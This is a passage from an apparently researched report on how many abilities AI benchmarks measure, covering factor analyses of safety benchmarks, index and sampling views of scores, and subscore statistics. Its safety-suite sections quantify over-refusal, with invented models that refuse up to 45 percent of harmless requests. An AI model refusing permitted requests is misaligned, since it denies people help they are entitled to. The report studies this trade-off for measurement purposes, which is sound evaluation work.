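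BBQ again looked like a reasoning test. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the text doesn't say. Ai2 used different models and a different method, so the agreement between the two studies makes this one of the better-supported findings about a single benchmark. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

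### Safety benchmarks on their own

In the study of eight safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the abilities of 134 models, compared with 75 percent for the ten capability benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Its RMSEA was 0.32. Two factors explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The comparative fit index was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so they chose three. The table adds how each benchmark was scored:

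| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller automatic classifiers and similarity measures |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

The factors match the scoring methods exactly. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring, some of this structure may come from the judges and not from the models. Scoring the AdvBench answers with a language model and repeating the analysis would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise the loadings and are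 not validated constructs.

Because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had estimated one ability per benchmark before looking for factors, they also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to 5,055 items. They then predicted the answers of language models left out of the fitting. A second ability improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The gain from the second ability is about 0.022 per answer, roughly what the two-dimensional map added on BBH. The BIC favoured two abilities. The researchers conclude firmly that there are at least two abilities, and more tentatively that there is a third.

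Stewart and colleagues found several abilities within HarmBench alone. They fitted a model with three abilities, one each for direct, scenario and copyright requests. Its log-loss on hidden answers was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best model with one ability. This means the typical probability assigned to the actual answer rose from 72 to 77 percent.

The three-ability model also had the better BIC. Stewart and colleagues fixed in advance which ability each item depends on, so the program estimated only one discrimination per item and the extra abilities added few parameters. Even when they gave every item the same discrimination, separating the three kinds of request reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

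The estimated correlation between the abilities for direct and scenario requests was 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing song lyrics depends mostly on what a model memorised during training, whereas the other requests test whether it recognises harm and declines. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from scenario requests reduced the log-loss only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278, so most of the evidence for several abilities comes from the copyright items. Using seven abilities based on the type of harm gave a log-loss of 0.255, almost the same as using three.

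HarmBench was the only one of four related datasets on the HELM Safety leaderboard that could be analysed this way. On the other three, the 81 models passed between 92 and 94 percent of items on average, which leaves too few failures to reveal any structure.

### What is unknown about the newest models

Several of these results come from old models. Federiakin downloaded the leaderboard data in November 2024. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard to new models in early 2025, so Hardy and colleagues' 4,000 models are no newer than that. Ai2 used only models released by March 2025. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' pool had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

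The safety studies include newer models. The HELM Safety data are from June 2026, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. But they included only the smaller models from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, and they left Claude Opus 4 out of the factor analysis because it lacked results on at least one benchmark. Desai and colleagues also analyzed separately the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and their findings held in both groups.

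The general factor's share of the variance is the result most likely to change among leading models, because they span a narrower range of general ability (restriction of range). A factor that explains 75 percent of the variance across a broad pool would explain only 43 percent among leading models if their standard deviation were half as large in general ability and unchanged in everything else. Someone choosing between a few leading models could therefore find larger differences between skills, relative to differences in overall ability, than these studies suggest.

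Newer models also do tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as repairing software, and none of the item-level studies in this section included such tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues included a benchmark of terminal tasks and one of customer-service tasks, which had loadings of 0.83 and 0.82 on their general factor. But they used only each benchmark's average score, which cannot reveal an ability specific to that benchmark.

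Testing directly how many abilities a benchmark measures in the leading models is difficult because there are so few of them. Even the 29 models in the Humanity's Last Exam study were too few to reliably detect closely related abilities. A dozen leading models from a few developers would give a much weaker test, and most items would not distinguish between them on benchmarks they have nearly mastered.

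## Whether a benchmark needs to measure only one ability

Evaluators who find that a benchmark measures several abilities still have to decide whether to publish its average. Some hold that a single score is meaningful only if all the items measure one ability. Others treat a benchmark as an index, like a price index, or as a sample of the tasks they care about, in which case it doesn't matter whether the items correlate. Still others argue that a strong general factor makes a benchmark unidimensional enough for ranking models, even if other abilities have a small effect on scores.

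A safety suite is a difficult case for all of these positions. Suppose a suite has 100 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, which it should answer. Three invented models have the same average:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Permissive model | 60% | 90% | 75% |
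| Middling model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Suppose also that scores on each half have a standard deviation of 10 points across the pool, and that the halves correlate at −0.6, in line with the trade-off in real safety benchmarks. The averages of the two halves then have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points.

### One ability behind one number

The case for requiring a benchmark to measure one ability rests on a causal view of measurement, in which a thermometer measures temperature because a change in temperature changes the reading. If a single ability causes a model's answers, a higher average is evidence of more of that ability. When two abilities cause them, the average doesn't show the level of either, because many combinations of the two produce the same average.

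The average score on a mixed benchmark also depends on the proportion of each kind of item, as in the algebra and history example. If the builder of the safety suite adds 100 more harmful requests, we expect the strict model's average to rise to 82 percent and the permissive model's to fall to 70 percent, although neither model has changed.

On this view, an evaluator should report the two halves separately and not interpret their average. Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, excludes negatively correlated parts from the analysis because they generally make a measurement procedure "ambiguous, if not meaningless".

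The best reply is that the average is accurate whatever caused the answers. Each model responded appropriately to 75 percent of the requests, and someone who expects a similar mix of requests can use that figure.

An evaluator might also say that the average measures a single ability, such as telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, can be used to estimate this ability. The estimate assumes that each request gives a model an impression of harm, that these impressions are normally distributed, and that the model refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold. Under these assumptions, the gap between the average impressions of harmful and harmless requests is 1.77 standard deviations for the strict model, 1.53 for the permissive model and 1.35 for the middling model. The middling model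 is therefore the worst at telling the requests apart, which its average score doesn't show.

Requiring a benchmark to measure only one ability is reasonable when it is used to support a claim such as "this model is better at recognising harm", but too strict when the claim is about how often a model responds appropriately.

### An index or a sample of tasks

Neuendorf's *Internal Consistency Reliability* explains a distinction that Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox drew in 1991 between indicators that are effects of a construct and indicators that cause or define it. Answers to four questions about self-esteem are effects of self-esteem, so they should correlate. Indicators of the second kind need not correlate. For example, socioeconomic status might combine education, income, occupational prestige and neighbourhood home values, and a raise increases a person's status without adding to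 their education.

A price index works the same way. If rent is 80 percent of a household's spending and rises by 2 percent, while fuel is the other 20 percent and rises by 30 percent, the index rises by 7.6 percent. Fuel belongs in the index even though its price moves independently of rent.

If a benchmark is an index, an item's low correlation with the total score is not a defect, and deleting the item changes what the index covers. A builder who defends a mixed benchmark as an index therefore can't consistently shorten it by keeping the items that correlate best with the total. Sijtsma's point that some attributes do not imply internal consistency supports this view.

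Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, objects to the causal part of the index view, arguing that treating measures as causes of a construct relies on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are difficult to defend. The causal claim is especially odd for a benchmark. A raise makes a person richer, but a correct answer is at most evidence of what the model could already do.

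Treating the items as a sample avoids this objection because it makes no claim about causes. If a builder draws 400 tasks at random from a defined collection and a model solves 70 percent of them, its success rate on the whole collection is about 70 percent, with a standard error of 2.3 points. This estimate holds even if the items have nothing in common. But few benchmarks are random samples. Builders often include the questions that were easiest to find or grade, so the average describes a mixture of questions that nobody chose deliberately.

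The weights are a problem for an index too. The statisticians behind a price index can survey what households buy, but model answers alone can't show how much each part of a benchmark should count. In the safety suite, equal weights imply a judgement about costs. Suppose that one in every 100 borderline requests is harmful. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the harmful requests deserve 1 percent of the weight:

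| Weighting | Strict model | Permissive model | Middling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for the two halves | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 1% harmful, errors equally costly | 55.4 | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| 1% harmful, answering a harmful request 50 times as costly | 68.4 | 79.9 | 75.0 |

The equal weighting is right only if answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. An evaluator who accepts the index view can publish the average, but should state what mix of requests they assume and how much worse they consider one error than the other.

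### A dominant factor and the ranking of models

The argument from a dominant factor is the most practical one. Stout's essential unidimensionality already allows minor abilities, and when the parts of a benchmark are strongly correlated, almost any reasonable weighting gives nearly the same ranking. For example, if two subject scores correlate at 0.92 and have equal spreads, their equally weighted average correlates at 0.99 with an average weighted 80 to 20.

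Models that do well on one MMLU subject tend to do well on the others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* analysed 4,272 models and found a median correlation of 0.92 between raw scores on pairs of subjects. It also estimated a separate ability for each of 56 subjects, and a general ability that is as close as possible to all of them on average. Ranking the models by general ability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by average subject score. The rank correlation was 0.958, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 models.

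When the researchers forced all 56 subject abilities to be identical, the rank correlation with the general ability was still 0.938, but 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. Items that separated models well within their own subject didn't fit the common order, so the statistical model gave many of them no weight. The plain average therefore produced a ranking closer to that of the detailed analysis than a one-ability IRT model did.

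It is unclear which ranking was more accurate for the models that moved. Many of the top models in the detailed analysis belong to one series, whose unusually strong scores users had questioned on the leaderboard's forum. The one-ability model ranked most of these models several hundred places lower. They might have real strengths in particular subjects, or their training data might have included the questions.

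In the safety suite, the difference between the two halves accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the standardised scores, and their sum accounts for the other 20 percent. The dominant factor is therefore readiness to refuse, which is unrelated to the average and would put the strict model at one end and the permissive model at the other. Changing the weights from 50–50 to 80–20 also produces a very different order, and the old and new averages correlate at only 0.64. A strong first factor supports a single ranking only if all the parts load on it in the same direction.

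### When a subscore adds information

A benchmark can report a score for each part instead of a single total, but a short part gives a noisy score. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed guidelines based on the error in estimating the true subscore, under which a subscore adds value if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate this with an invented candidate on a teacher certification test. The candidate scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, and 75 in total, where the average was 78.6. The mathematics subscore has a reliability of 0.85, so the best prediction of the candidate's true mathematics score from it is 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1. The best prediction from the total is 18.3, which is closer to the mathematics average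 because the candidate's total was close to average.

To decide which prediction is generally better, Haberman compared the share of variance in true subscores that each one explains. For the subscore, this share is its reliability. For the total, it is

(covariance of the true subscore with the total)² / (variance of the true subscore × variance of the total)

Suppose a benchmark has 5 algebra items and 95 history items, each scaled to have a variance of 1. Items from the same subject correlate at 0.20 and items from different subjects at 0.16, so the two abilities correlate at 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

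1. The algebra subscore has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.20 = 9, of which 25 × 0.20 = 5 is true variance. Its reliability is 5/9, or 0.56.
2. The true algebra score has a covariance of 5 + 5 × 95 × 0.16 = 81 with the total.
3. The total has a variance of 9 for algebra, 1,881 for history and 152 for their overlap, which makes 2,042.
4. The total explains 81² / (5 × 2,042) = 0.64 of the variance in true algebra scores.

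The algebra subscore fails because 0.56 is less than 0.64. An evaluator who wants to know how good a model is at algebra would do better to look at a total that is 95 percent history. The outcome changes with the number of algebra items, in a benchmark of 100 items, and with the correlation between the abilities:

| Algebra items | Correlation between abilities | Share explained by the subscore | Share explained by the total | Subscore adds value? |
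|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.64 | No |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.90 | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | Yes |

The subscore in the last row passes the criterion because the total score predicts algebra ability even less accurately, but the subscore's reliability of 0.56 is still low. A subscore can pass the criterion and still be too imprecise for a particular decision.

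Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer an approximation to the ratio of the two shares:

1.15 + 0.51 × (reliability of the subscore) − 0.67 × (true correlation with the rest of the test)

A value above 1 means that the subscore adds information. The approximation gives the right decision in all four rows above. It also matched Haberman's criterion on all 12 subscores of two medical and public health exams, where 4 of the 12 met the criterion.

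Subscores on tests for people usually add no value beyond the total score. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of 25 surveyed tests had no subscore with added value. Simulations suggested that a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to add value. Brennan shows that, in Haberman's data, none of the three verbal subscores on the old SAT, a US college admissions exam, added value beyond the overall verbal score. The overall verbal score predicted true ability on the 19 analogy questions as well as an analogy section 135 percent longer would have. The verbal score did add value beyond the combined verbal and mathematics score.

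A subscore based on only a few questions can easily mislead people. Sinharay and colleagues split a teacher test into three similar forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. Of 384 people who scored high in mathematics and low in science on one form, only 68 percent scored higher in mathematics than in science on each of the other two. Benchmark builders who report results for categories of ten questions can expect similar reversals.

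Large benchmarks have the opposite problem, since nearly any difference between their parts passes. Paquin and Jain estimate that STEM and non-STEM abilities on MMLU correlate at 0.965. If the items in both sections vary equally, the total score can explain at most 96 percent of the variance in true STEM scores. Even if the 3,153 STEM items had an average correlation of only 0.02, their subscore would have a reliability of 0.98, which is above that limit, so it would pass. Passing doesn't mean the difference between the two abilities is large enough to matter to someone choosing a model.

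The two halves of the safety suite pass easily. If each half has a reliability of 0.90, the total explains only 12.5 percent of the variance in true scores on either half. An evaluator who publishes only the average therefore discards most of what the suite measured.

Haberman's criterion is less certain when few models have taken a benchmark. It relies on estimates from a sample and ignores their variability (*Added Value of Subscores*, 2026). With 29 models, an estimated reliability of 0.70 for ten items has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.84. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to replace the simple comparison with statistical tests.

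### Alternatives to one total

Evaluators who don't want to publish only a total have four main options:

| What to report | What it requires | Dependence on the model pool |
|---|---|---|
| Subscores | Content labels and enough items in each area | None for the scores themselves, but the pool affects whether they add information |
| A general factor and group factors | Answers to individual items from many models, and several items for each factor | Strong, because the pool determines the factors |
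| A multi-domain IRT profile | Answers to individual items from many models, content labels and heavier computation | Strong, because the scale and the general ability are relative to the pool |
| Ability levels from demand annotation | Scoring rubrics, an annotator for every item and the answers of one model | None for the ability levels, but they depend on the rubrics and the items |

**Subscores** take the least work and are the easiest to explain. An evaluator can make them more accurate by combining each one with the total. For the candidate who scored 12 in mathematics, the combined estimate is 14.4, which lies between the predictions from the subscore alone and the total alone. For science on that test, the subscore alone explained 0.72 of the variance, the total alone explained 0.79, and the two combined explained 0.83. However, combining gives two models with identical algebra answers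 different algebra scores if their history answers differ. It also pulls unusual models towards what their totals predict, and its weights depend on the pool of models.

**A general factor with group factors** did best overall in the comparison by Hardy and colleagues, but they had answers from more than 4,000 models. For the safety suite, either the general factor would be readiness to refuse or there would be none, so this option doesn't justify using the average.

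**A multi-domain IRT profile** gives each model an ability in every subject. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* estimates these abilities together, with a penalty that pulls each one towards the model's general ability. With no penalty, each subject is estimated separately, which is noisy for subjects with few items, and with an infinite penalty all subjects share one ability. The method uses a value in between, chosen by how well it predicts hidden answers. In simulations with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 items, this version estimated subject abilities much more accurately than separate fitting did.

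On MMLU, the profile shows that a single score is enough for most subjects, which were nearly identical to the general ability, with a median correlation of 0.99. College mathematics correlated with it at only 0.66. But about 98 percent of the models were variants that the community made from a fairly small set of base models, so the profile partly describes how those variants differ.

**Demand annotation** examines the questions themselves instead of the correlations between them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or modelling other people's minds. Each rubric runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On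 a sample of questions, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions, on which Llama 3.1 405B got 62 percent right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest of these questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. Average accuracy alone can't show whether a model is weak or the test is hard. According to *ADeLe*, a Microsoft article about the study, one model can score above 90 percent on an undemanding "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 percent on a demanding one.

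The ability levels don't depend on which other models took the test. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with factor analysis, which gave three factors in the study by Burnell and colleagues and one general factor in a later study with a different set of models. Annotation also allows predictions about results on new questions. A simple classifier using the ratings predicted success with an AUC of 0.84 on questions from familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on benchmarks it had not seen. It trained in four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for a fine-tuned language model that did about as well on familiar benchmarks but much worse on new ones.

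However, the rubrics fix the list of abilities in advance. Two demands can be clearly different in the questions even if every model that is better at one of the matching abilities is also better at the other, and annotating the questions won't reveal this. The estimates can also mix abilities. A question that demands level 4 in both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both scales, so a model that lacks the knowledge gets a lower estimate for logic.

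Zhou and colleagues leave safety demands for future work, but the same approach would suit the safety suite. An annotator could rate how harmful each request is from 0 to 5, and an evaluator could plot a model's refusal rate at each level. The level at which the model refuses half the requests would measure its strictness, and the steepness of the curve would measure how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Both numbers would come from that model's answers alone, and neither would require deciding how to weight refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones.
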